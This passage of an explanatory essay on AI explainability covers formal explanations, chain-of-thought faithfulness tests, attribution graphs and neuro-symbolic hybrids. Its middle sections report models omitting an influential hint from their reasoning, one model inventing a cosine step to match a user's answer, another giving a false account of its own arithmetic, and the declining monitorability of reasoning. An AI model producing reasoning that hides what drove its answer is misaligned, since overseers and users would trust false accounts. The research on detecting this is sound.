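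For a specific enough question, testing the model directly may work better. For example, an engineer may worry that a network for reading X-rays depends on a watermark in the corner. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing those pixels many times and checking whether the output changes. They calculate that, if the output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 queries would detect sensitivity to ten such pixels over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The test would cover only the watermark, but the engineer would know how far to trust the result.

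### Formal explanations of networks

Programs can also compute provably correct abductive explanations for a network. As with a decision tree, the usual method releases unnecessary inputs one at a time, but for a network a verifier has to check whether each release could change the answer. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that each check is NP-complete and that an image needs one check per pixel. Its method saves time by checking a smaller network, built so that any set of inputs sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original.

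Checking each input separately and releasing all the harmless ones together would be faster but wrong. For example, the first loan applicant would still get the loan after losing either the guarantor or the income, but not after losing both.

Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, found a way to release many inputs at once. They calculate a limit on the combined effect of a whole group and release the group if the limit is too small to change the answer. They then use an exact verifier to remove any unnecessary pixels that remain. Their average results give an idea of the networks that formal methods can now explain:

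| Task | Network | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (784 pixels) | two hidden layers of 10 neurons | 224 | 14 seconds |
| Handwritten digits (784 pixels) | two convolutional layers, then 20 neurons | 114 | 34 seconds |
| Traffic signs (32 × 32, colour) | two convolutional layers, then 20 neurons | 322 | 138 seconds |
| Everyday objects (1,024 pixels) | ResNet-2B, with five convolutional and two other layers | about 783, possibly more than necessary | about 32 minutes |

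A convolutional layer applies the same small filter all over an image. The first network has about 8,000 parameters. ResNet-2B has roughly 100,000 in its last two layers, still several hundred times fewer than the ordinary ResNet that Gilpin and colleagues described. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on ResNet-2B, so the pixels in its explanations are proven to be sufficient, but some may be unnecessary.

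These guarantees are also narrower than the one in the loan example, where a guarantor secured approval whatever the other facts were. For the digits, the proof covers changes of at most 5% of the brightness range to each pixel outside the explanation, and for ResNet-2B, changes of less than 1%. A larger change could still alter the answer. The explanation for ResNet-2B also contains about three quarters of the image, so a person looking at it would learn little about why the network classified the image as a dog.

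## Whether a language model's written reasoning matches its computation

Even the largest network in those formal experiments was tiny compared with a language model, which can have hundreds of billions of parameters. But a language model can write out its reasoning in ordinary English before it answers. Given the lender's policy and the details of the first applicant, who has all three advantages, it might write:

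> The applicant has a stable income and no past default. Under the policy these are enough together, so the loan should be approved.

Like the rule trace for the same applicant, this chain of thought names two facts, applies a rule to them and reaches a conclusion. But a rule-based program can approve the loan only by firing a rule, whereas a language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating each token from all the text so far, including the question. Its calculation of the word "approved" may therefore depend on the guarantor in the question and hardly at all on the reasoning it has just written. The model could even write a valid argument for refusal and then approve the loan.

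The written reasoning can also be part of the computation. A network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. Once it has written an intermediate result, it can use that result as input for every later token. Only experiments can show whether a particular answer depended on the text before it. Researchers have mostly tested this by damaging the text or by adding a hint to the question.

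### Cutting and corrupting the text

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cut a model's reasoning short after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. If the answer was the same as with the complete reasoning, the remaining sentences had probably made no difference. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Without any reasoning, the model got 96% of the easiest science questions and 28% of the algebra problems right. Writing out the steps raised its accuracy on the algebra to 43%.

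The researchers also inserted mistakes into the reasoning, and in one problem the model's answer clearly depended on the altered text. In that problem, 30% of a population own a TV and 24% of those people own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. When they changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model continued from the false figure and got 6%. That was not one of the answer choices, so it picked 4.67% from the list.

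When rows of dots replaced the written reasoning, the model was no more accurate than with no reasoning at all, so the benefit of writing apparently doesn't come just from having more tokens in which to calculate. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, so the model was apparently not storing useful information in its choice of words.

These tests measure how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, which is related to faithfulness but not the same. Lanham and colleagues point out that a model may compute its answer before writing the reasoning, and the reasoning may still describe that computation correctly.

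They also found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks, perhaps because those models could do the tasks without written reasoning. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more, which seems to suggest the opposite, so the effect of size is unsettled.

### Planting a hint

A chain of thought might affect a model's answer but omit something that affected it more. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested for this by adding a bias to the question, such as a suggested answer. The bias changed the models' answers, but their reasoning did not mention it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on two newer models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so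 39% of the time.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) describes both studies and extends the test to 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. The hints included a statement that a Stanford professor favoured that answer and a claim that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of the 10,276 switches.

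That figure comes from using another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method accepted any reasoning that contained telltale words, and left the remaining cases to a panel of three other models. The two methods sometimes gave very different results:

| Model | Acknowledged the hint, by Claude's judgement | By keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
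| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

Part of the difference comes from what counts as an acknowledgement. Reasoning can mention the professor in passing and then present the answer as the result of independent analysis. The wording of the hints probably matters too. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in the study by Chen and colleagues, and Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement could explain the gap. Readers therefore need to know the hints and the method of judging to interpret a model's score.

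The models acknowledged some hints much more often than others. They acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9%, and the claim that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5%. The last figure is less certain because the models switched answers only 650 times in nearly 6,000 attempts with that hint, and some of those answers might have changed with any rewording of the prompt.

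Someone who reads only a model's final answer will usually not learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned it in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though a model that writes short answers would leave out most of its reasoning anyway.

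### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses faithfulness with completeness, since any short account of a network's computation leaves things out. They repeated the test on three small models, and it classed at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought as unfaithful. But some of these chains passed other tests. In one setting, replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer in 60% of the cases that had failed the hint test, so in those cases the text had contributed to the answer even though it omitted the hint.

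Zaman and Srivastava also generated many chains for each question. With the professor hint, the probability that at least one of 16 chains would mention the professor was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. They take this as evidence that the models often leave the hint out for brevity. With two less conspicuous hints, one of which marked the suggested answer with black squares, generating more chains hardly raised the probability that any of them would mention the hint.

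Their distinction is sound, but it doesn't help a reader who has to rely on a single chain. If that chain omits the hint, fifteen other attempts at the same question are no use to the reader. The omission is also worse than the one in the loan program's rule trace, which left out the guarantor because the program had never checked for one. In the hint test, the chain leaves out something that did change the answer.

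Researchers can also test the reasoning by changing the network instead of the text. They train the network to forget the information in one reasoning step, then check whether its answer changes. Different tests can give conflicting results for the same model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trained models to do better on tests that alter the text or on tests that alter the network. It found the two kinds of faithfulness "related but asymmetric", so training a model to pass one test does not guarantee that it will pass another.

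Reasoning can mislead even when it discusses the issue that decided the output. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models stayed faithful to source texts they might regard as wrong or harmful. In 65.1% of Claude Sonnet's chains, the model reasoned that the source was misinformation, and its output then departed from the source. A reader who saw this reasoning without the original instruction would probably find it responsible, and would not know that the model had replaced the task. OpenAI's GPT-4o more often discussed the document's structure and then departed from the document without comment.

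*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. When a model writes no steps, researchers have to look inside the network to learn how it reached its answer.

### Features and attribution graphs

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers first need better units. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a second network to imitate parts of the language model using *features*, artificial neurons of which only a few are active at a time. In simplified form, if *x* is the list of numbers entering a layer, the features *a* and the imitation *ŷ* of the layer's output are

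*a* = *f*(*W*<sub>in</sub>*x*)  and  *ŷ* = *W*<sub>out</sub>*a*

where *f* sets small values to zero. Training adjusts the two grids of weights to minimise

‖*ŷ* − *y*‖² + *λ* × (penalty for active features)

where *y* is the layer's real output. The first term rewards accurate imitation, and the second keeps most features silent. People then label each feature by reading the passages of text that activate it. One feature might be active on passages about Texas, for instance.

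For a particular prompt, the researchers draw an *attribution graph*, which shows how the active features influence each other and the output. The strength of the arrow from feature *s* to feature *t* is

*a<sub>s</sub>* × *w<sub>s→t</sub>*

that is, the activity of *s* multiplied by the weight connecting it to *t*. The strengths of all the arrows into a feature add up to the total that determines its activity. A complete graph can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential parts, and people group similar features by hand.

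*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. The graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut as well.

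The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by changing the model's internal values. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that a representation of the state helped produce the answer, even though the state's name appeared in neither the question nor the answer.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

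Schoolchildren learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the correct answer, 95, but its attribution graph shows a different method with several calculations running in parallel:

1. One group of features estimates the size of the sum. It combines "near 36" with "near 60" to get "near 92".
2. Another group handles the last digits. It has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
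3. Later features combine the two results. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The graph also contains a path of intermediate precision, but nothing that corresponds to carrying the 1. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the features for the last digit of the sum became much less active, while the estimate of the sum's size changed little. The model then answered 98. The 8 would fit the last digit of 9 plus 9, but the researchers warn against reading too much into it, because suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, which has no such explanation.

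The features for 6 and 9 also work outside arithmetic exercises. One academic citation was to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960, so the citation's year was 1995. The same features helped the model predict that year. When the researchers replaced them with the features for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It described the school method, including "carried the 1", which is a correct way to add the numbers but not the way the model had added them. The model had presumably learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, and had separately learned to add as training adjusted its weights until its answers were right.

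The model gave that description after its answer, so it was a post-hoc explanation rather than a chain of thought. If the model had written the steps first, it could have used the written 15 and the carried 1 to work out the answer, and its description might have been true. The features would still have had to add 6 and 9 somehow, but the larger calculation could have followed the written steps.

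### Correct and incorrect accounts

A written explanation can also match what researchers find inside the model. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abnormal liver tests, and asked the model which symptom to ask about next. It suggested asking about visual disturbances. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active inside the model, although the prompt never used the word. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about a loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem. The model's original answer went on to give preeclampsia as the reason for its suggestion, so its explanation was right about at least one important step.

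The graphs can also expose false reasoning written before an answer. In one problem, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, but it cannot calculate that cosine directly. The prompt said the user had worked out the final answer as 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. The graph showed that it had got the 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning changed to reach the new one.

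Cutting or corrupting the text might not have revealed this, because the final 4 could well have depended on the written 0.8. The reasoning would then have seemed to matter, even though it falsely implied that the model had calculated a cosine to get 0.8. By contrast, when the model needed the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it calculated the square root of 64, and it still got the right answer when the user suggested a wrong one.

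### What the maps leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from these successes, and even there the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They also already suspected what they would find when they examined the cosine problem, and auditing a model without a suspicion is harder.

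One reason for the failures is that the graph describes the imitation rather than the language model. In a test on a smaller language model, the best imitation predicted the same next token in only 50% of cases, though the test left out the easiest tokens. The researchers therefore add *error nodes* for each prompt they study, which supply the difference between the imitation and the original. The corrected version reproduces the original's output exactly on that prompt, but may still reach it by different steps. When the researchers altered features in both, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but became less similar over further layers.

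Nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the graph has no arrows leading into them. In one example, a user asked in scrambled spelling for a program to steal passwords, and the model refused. Almost every node for the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace how the request led to the refusal.

The graphs also treat attention, the component that moves information between words, as fixed. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph linked the answer B to features marking B as the correct choice, but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. Anthropic has since extended the graphs to cover attention, though many questions about it remain open.

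Another gap is that the graphs show only active features by default, but a model may give a wrong answer because something suppressed its "can't answer" features. MYCIN could explain why it had ruled out streptococcus because its history tree included failed rules. To ask a similar question about a language model, a researcher has to guess which of millions of inactive features might have mattered.

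### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Suppose these gaps were filled. There might still be more than one explanation that passed every test. The lender's policy shows how this could happen, because

(*S* ∧ *N*) ∨ *G*  and  (*S* ∨ *G*) ∧ (*N* ∨ *G*)

give the same answer for all eight kinds of applicant. The first formula checks whether income and credit record are good enough together, or whether there is a guarantor. The second checks that a guarantor could make up for a bad income, and separately that a guarantor could make up for a bad record. In a rule-based program, an auditor can read which version the programmer wrote. In a network, the answers alone can't show whether it uses either.

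Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that examining a network's internals may not show which computation it performs. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every *circuit*, meaning a part of the network that connects its inputs to its output. They kept one circuit at a time, deleted everything else and checked whether the circuit still computed "exclusive or". They found 85 different circuits that did so perfectly. On average, each of these could be interpreted as a set of logical operations in more than 500 ways.

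Deleting everything else shows that a circuit is sufficient, but the complete network might not rely on it. The researchers therefore also ran a stricter test, similar to swapping Texas for California. They started from two possible algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps, even when the researchers altered those steps. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

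Networks had fewer explanations when they were trained to do several tasks at once, and more when they were larger. Language models are much larger and do many more tasks, so the result may not carry over to them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

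The arithmetic in each of these networks is known exactly, but more than one short description may make it understandable. An engineer who wants to predict or change a network's behaviour can use any description that works, but the question of which reason the network used in a particular case may have no single answer.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Written reasoning is most informative when a model cannot do the task without it, as in many of the algebra problems. Reading it can also help catch misbehaviour, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* says this can be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of reasoning typically revealed more, and that the most advanced models tested could generally, though not perfectly, be monitored this way.

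The advantage may not last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommended investing in monitoring models' written reasoning but warned that such monitoring may be fragile. More recently, *Astra is hard to monitor* quoted OpenAI's report on its Astra model, which found less evidence of misbehaviour in the model's reasoning than in that of earlier models.

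A monitor that misses some cases can still be worthwhile because catching the others prevents harm, but a loan applicant needs the explanation of one decision to be right. If a lender's model wrote faithful reasoning 90% of the time, the unfaithful 10% would look much the same. Unless the model passes its reasoning to a solver or a proof checker, nothing guarantees that the written steps led to its answer.

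A tester can at least check what the written reasoning implies. *Position* (2026) describes a test in which the tester changes the factors that a chain of thought presented as decisive and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. Suppose a model approved the second loan applicant, who has a past default, and wrote that the guarantor decided the case. A tester could remove the guarantor and see whether the model now refuses. The same test could mislead with the first applicant. A model that correctly applied the policy would still approve that loan without the guarantor, because the income and the clean record are also enough. A tester who expected a refusal might then reject the original explanation, even if the model had relied on the guarantor.

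## Combining networks with rules and logic

Many researchers have tried to combine networks with explicit rules, hoping to get both a network's skill with images and text and a trace that a person can check. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 such studies from January 2017 to June 2025 and sorted them by the stage at which symbols are used. In 79 studies, researchers extracted rules from a trained network. In 71, they injected rules during training. The other 123 described hybrids, which use symbols in each decision. Since 2020, work on injection and hybrids has grown quickly while work on extraction has levelled off. Studies with human participants were scarce, so the case for these explanations rests largely on their form, with little evidence from tests with readers.

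Injection is the least useful approach for someone who wants a trace. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical method, which adds a penalty during training whenever the network's outputs break a rule. After training, nothing checks the outputs against the rule, so the network may still break it on a new case, and it leaves no record of having applied it. Extraction and hybrids do produce a trace, but in each design it covers only part of the path from raw input to conclusion.

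### Extracting rules from a trained network

Some extraction methods read the values of a network's internal units. Others only submit inputs and record the answers, as LIME does.

Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, read the internal units and write the result as an answer set program. They illustrate the method on a tiny network that computes "exclusive or" for two inputs. The network has four units in its first hidden layer and two in its second. The method works backward from the output:

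1. It records the value of every unit for each training example, then learns a decision tree that predicts the answer from the second hidden layer. One unit, which we can call B, is enough. If B is at most −0.372, the answer is 0.
2. It learns another tree that predicts from the first hidden layer whether B is that low. Again one unit, A, is enough. B is low when A is either at most 0.223 or above 0.746.
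3. It learns when A takes those values from the inputs. A is low when both inputs are 0 and high when both are 1.

The extracted program therefore amounts to this:

```
both inputs are 0    ->  A is low
both inputs are 1    ->  A is high
A is low or high     ->  B is low
B is low             ->  answer 0
B is not low         ->  answer 1
```

The program gives the right answer for all four possible inputs, and its trace passes through real units of the network. But the network calculates B from all four units in the first layer, while the rules use only A. A is enough to predict B on these examples, though that doesn't mean B depends only on A.

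Trieu and Son also tested larger networks on 1,000 artificial cases with ten inputs, only two of which affected the answer. The networks were right in 95.1% to 96.3% of cases and the extracted rules in 92.6% to 94%. When three inputs affected the answer, the best networks scored 90.3% to 92.3% and their rules 80.7% to 83.4%. A decision tree learned directly from the data scored only 84.4% on the easier task and 52.3% on the harder one. The networks had learned patterns that the tree missed, and the extracted rules captured much of what they had learned.

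The extracted program grows in proportion to the network, and Trieu and Son concede that it may be hard to inspect by eye. It was more useful for simplifying the network. It indicated that only a few hidden units mattered on the harder task, so they cut the number of units from 128 to 10 without losing accuracy.

In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) derive rules from a network's answers without looking inside it. Their program keeps a population of 100 rule sets and, for 200 generations, recombines and alters the ones that best match those answers. They applied it to networks trained on medical data about breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. When they rewarded short rule sets as well as accurate ones, the rules for one breast cancer network shrank from an average of 38.6 conditions to 1.5, and their accuracy on ordinary patients stayed at 94.7%. A doctor could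 memorise rules that short, but the rules can hardly describe how the network reached its answers, since it passes all the patient's measurements through 48 hidden units.

### What 95% fidelity means for one decision

The usual measure of extracted rules is *fidelity*, the share of cases in which the rules and the network give the same answer:

fidelity = (number of cases where rules(*x*) = network(*x*)) / (number of cases)

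Suppose a lender uses a network to decide 100 loan applications and explains the decisions with extracted rules whose fidelity is 95%, so the rules give the opposite answer in five cases. If the network refused a loan that the rules would have approved, the applicant receives a reason for approval, which doesn't explain the refusal. These disagreements may be concentrated among refused applicants, who are the most likely to ask for a reason. If the network refused 20 people and all five disagreements are among them, a quarter of the refused applicants receive a reason for the wrong decision.

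The lender can catch these cases by running both programs on every application and withholding the explanation when their answers differ. In the other 95, the programs give the same answer but may reach it for different reasons. For the applicant with all three advantages, the explanation from the rules might cite the income and clean record when the network had relied on the guarantor.

Published figures need care here, because Trieu and Son use "fidelity" for something else, the accuracy of the rules as a percentage of the accuracy of the network. Two programs can be equally accurate and make their mistakes on different cases. Accuracy does set limits on agreement, though. When there are only two possible answers, the programs disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other wrong. Disagreement is therefore lowest if their errors overlap as much as possible and highest if they don't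 overlap at all. Four of the published results give these limits:

| Test | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| xDNN(ASP), two inputs matter | 96.3% | 94.0% | 90.3% to 97.7% |
| xDNN(ASP), three inputs matter | 91.9% | 83.4% | 75.3% to 91.5% |
| NeuroRule, breast cancer, ordinary patients | 100% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| NeuroRule, breast cancer, unusual patients | 75.9% | 90.9% | 66.8% to 85.0% |

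The unusual patients had extreme measurements, and Kodavanti and colleagues had kept them out of the network's training data. The rules diagnosed these patients much better than the network did, which Kodavanti and colleagues rightly count as a success for diagnosis. But the difference in accuracy also means that the rules and the network disagreed on at least 15 in every 100 of these patients, so the rules were a poor explanation of the network for the patients about whom a doctor would most want one. A hospital with these results might do better to drop the network and use the rules, whose trace would then explain each diagnosis exactly.

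Fidelity also depends on which cases the method uses to query the network. Kodavanti and colleagues repeated the extraction without the original data, feeding the network random values within each measurement's normal range in the dataset. For the network that was right about every ordinary patient, the rules' agreement with the network fell from 94.7% to 92.7%. The new rules had to match the network's behaviour on combinations of measurements that few real patients have.

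A trace from extracted rules is a complete record of what the rules did, but it does not extend to the network. To relate the rules to the network, the reader has only the percentage of cases in which their outputs match.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A hybrid can use rules to make the decision, so there is no separate network whose output could differ from theirs. In a *concept bottleneck model*, a network scores the input for concepts that people chose and named, such as whether a photograph of a road contains a red light. A simpler second stage then calculates the answer from those scores. The explanation lists the concepts and shows how they led to the answer.

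The scores can encode information beyond the concepts they are named for. Suppose a lender trains such a model on scanned applications and past decisions, with just two concepts, stable income and no past default. The past decisions also depended on whether there was a guarantor, whose signature appears on the scanned application. For applicants with a stable income, the network might learn to give income a score of 0.98 if there is a guarantor and 0.91 if there isn't. The second stage can then learn to approve people with a past default only when the income score is above 0.95. The explanation for such an approval would cite a very stable income, even though the approval depended on the guarantor.

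This is *concept leakage*. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as the accuracy a model has beyond the best that anyone could achieve from the true concepts:

leakage = max(model's accuracy − best accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

In the loan example, someone who knew only the two concepts would always be right about applicants with a stable income and no default, and right half the time about everyone else. If the eight kinds of applicant are equally common, that person would be right 62.5% of the time. A model that got all eight right would have a leakage of 37.5 percentage points.

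Leakage also interferes with corrections. A loan officer who confirms an applicant's income might raise the score from 0.91 to 1. The model would then approve the loan as if the applicant had a guarantor. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to round every score to yes or no before the second stage uses it. Scores of 0.98 and 0.91 would both become yes, and the resulting fall in the loan model's accuracy would alert the lender that something was missing from the list of concepts.

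A low leakage score doesn't guarantee a good explanation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more the predicted concepts revealed about the answer than the true concepts did. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.0523 and an energy-based design only 0.0017. But the energy-based design predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so its concepts didn't have to contain extra information about the answer.

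*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage does not necessarily make a model less interpretable. When the list of concepts is incomplete, a model needs another source of information to be accurate, and developers can train leaky models to respond properly to corrections. The paper's example has 22 scores for named concepts and 500 unnamed scores. This design at least makes it clear that the named concepts are only part of the information the model uses. The loan applicant is worse off, because the extra information is inside a score labelled "stable income".

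### Concepts that the network chooses

Another way to avoid an incomplete list is to let the network learn its own concepts. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) does this for ImageNet photographs. It inserts a layer of 8,192 or 16,384 learned concepts, few of them active at any one place in an image. All later layers compute the prediction from these concepts alone, so FaCT doesn't need the error nodes used in attribution graphs of language models.

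The model also uses a special type of layer with no learned offsets. For any particular image, a stack of such layers gives the same result as a single weighted sum, so the contributions add up exactly at both levels:

score for "school bus" = sum of the concepts' contributions

activity of a concept = sum of the pixels' contributions

In one photograph, a concept for the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the score for "school bus". In another, the model misclassified basketball as volleyball, and concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both scores. Adding the concept layer reduced accuracy by less than three percentage points.

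The weights in these sums change from image to image, so a contribution of 4.3% does not by itself show what the score would be if the bus were blue. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested the contributions by deleting concepts in order of contribution. The scores fell faster than when they ordered the deletions by other measures of importance, which is good evidence that the contributions identify concepts the model needs.

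The trace doesn't explain what the concepts mean. Training gives them numbers instead of names, so people have to work out what each one detects from the images that activate it most. Software can suggest names, but it called the concept for limbs "flexible" and the one for a person in a shirt "rugby".

### Right sums from the wrong digits

In other hybrids the second stage is a logic program. DeepProbLog is the best known of these, and its standard demonstration is adding two handwritten digits. A network looks at each image and gives a probability to each digit from 0 to 9. Marconato and colleagues explain how the program combines them. In simplified form, the probability of an answer *y* for an input *x* is

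*P*(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *P*(*c* | *x*)

where the sum runs over every combination of concepts *c* from which the rules derive *y*. Say the network gives the first image a probability of 0.9 of being a 3 and 0.1 of being an 8, and the second image 0.8 of being a 2 and 0.2 of being a 7. The sum is 5 with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. It is 10 with probability 0.26, because both 3 + 7 and 8 + 2 make 10, and 15 with probability 0.02. The program answers 5, and its trace is as clear as any in this field: the first digit is 3, the second is 2, and 3 + 2 = 5.

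The developers give the network pairs of images labelled only with the sum of their digits, and training adjusts the network until the sums are correct. This saves a lot of labelling, but training doesn't directly check whether the network identifies each digit correctly.

Marconato and colleagues give a toy case with two training examples. Images of 4 and 5 are labeled with their sum, 9, and images of 3 and 2 with theirs, 5. A network that reads every digit correctly fits both examples, but so does one that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. The second network's trace for the first pair would be 3 + 6 = 9, which is valid arithmetic and gives the right answer even though both digits are wrong. Marconato and colleagues call this a *reasoning shortcut*. The mistake shows up only when the digits appear in new pairs. For example, the network would read a 4 and a 2 as 3 and 1, and answer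 4 instead of 6.

More examples help only if they rule out the wrong readings. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) discusses a version of the task with only four kinds of pair: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. A network can read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3, and get every sum right, however many images it sees. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) notes that the version with all hundred pairs is provably free of shortcuts. Two 4s must sum to 8, so a network that reads every 4 as the same digit must read it as 4. The same holds for the other digits.

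That argument relies on the network reading each image separately. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that a network could otherwise report an 8 and a 2 for every pair that sums to 10, without learning to read digits. It addresses this by supplying one labelled image of each digit to establish what the digits look like.

Few tasks have rules as informative as those of addition. Marconato and colleagues describe a self-driving car that must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The two concepts have the same role in the rule, so a network can confuse them without making the car do the wrong thing. The car may stop for a pedestrian while the trace shows a red light as the reason. If a second rule lets the car proceed in emergencies when there are no pedestrians, the same confusion would let it drive on despite a pedestrian.

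Testing the car's driving under the first rule would not have revealed this, and neither would checking the logic of the rules, because the rules are correct. Someone has to compare the concepts with labelled images. Marconato and colleagues review about a dozen ways to prevent shortcuts and conclude that doing so well without a lot of labelling is still an open problem. In these hybrids, the trace shows exactly how the answer follows from the concepts, but it doesn't show whether the concept called "red light" means a red light.

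### Explaining the logic first

Dividing the work between the network and the rules makes the network in these hybrids easier to explain. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Paul, Yu and colleagues, 2024) computes abductive explanations in two stages. The first finds a smallest set of concepts that guarantees the answer under the rules. The second examines the network, but only for the parts of the input that supplied those concepts.

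One of their examples has six images of handwritten binary digits, which make up the numbers 000 and 101. The system has to decide whether the first number is greater, and it answers no. Writing the digits as *a*, *b*, *c* and *x*, *y*, *z*, the rule for a positive answer is

4*a* + 2*b* + *c* > 4*x* + 2*y* + *z*

If *a* is 0, the left side is at most 3. If *x* is 1, the right side is at least 4. These two digits are enough to show that the right side is larger, so the other four images need no explanation. A verifier then examines the images of *a* and *x* separately and finds a set of pixels in each that guarantees the network's classification.

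The saving is larger in a puzzle based on the game Pacman. Given an image of a 5 × 5 grid, the system must find the length of the shortest path from the player to a flag that avoids the ghosts. To explain why the path is at least five steps long, the method keeps the player and the flag and drops the ghosts one by one, unless dropping one would open a shorter path. On average, the explanation needed about 18% of the squares and 16% of the pixels, and took eight minutes to compute. Its guarantee holds however the other pixels change, whereas the formal explanations of ordinary image networks covered only tiny changes in brightness.

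Paul and colleagues also trained a single network to solve the whole puzzle. It was too large for the verifier, and it solved 89% of the test puzzles, while the hybrid solved all of them. SHAP's explanations of this network covered 70% of the image. SHAP worked no better when applied to the hybrid as a black box, taking nearly 21 hours per puzzle and returning pixels scattered over all 25 squares.

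The method requires a network that reads each part of the input independently, so it suits grids and rows of digits better than ordinary photographs. It also does not address shortcuts. For the self-driving car, it could prove that certain pixels force the network to report a red light, even if those pixels show a pedestrian.

### Language models that write logic for a solver

Stan and colleagues also describe hybrids in which a network calls a symbolic solver when it needs one. A language model might translate a question into logical formulas, pass them to the solver and report the result. Unlike a chain of thought, the solver's derivation is the process that produced the answer, and anyone can check it. The remaining risk is that the model mistranslates the question.

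The loan policy shows how easily it can. Without its brackets, the policy reads "stable income and no past default or a guarantor", and a language model could translate this in two ways:

(*S* ∧ *N*) ∨ *G*  or  *S* ∧ (*N* ∨ *G*)

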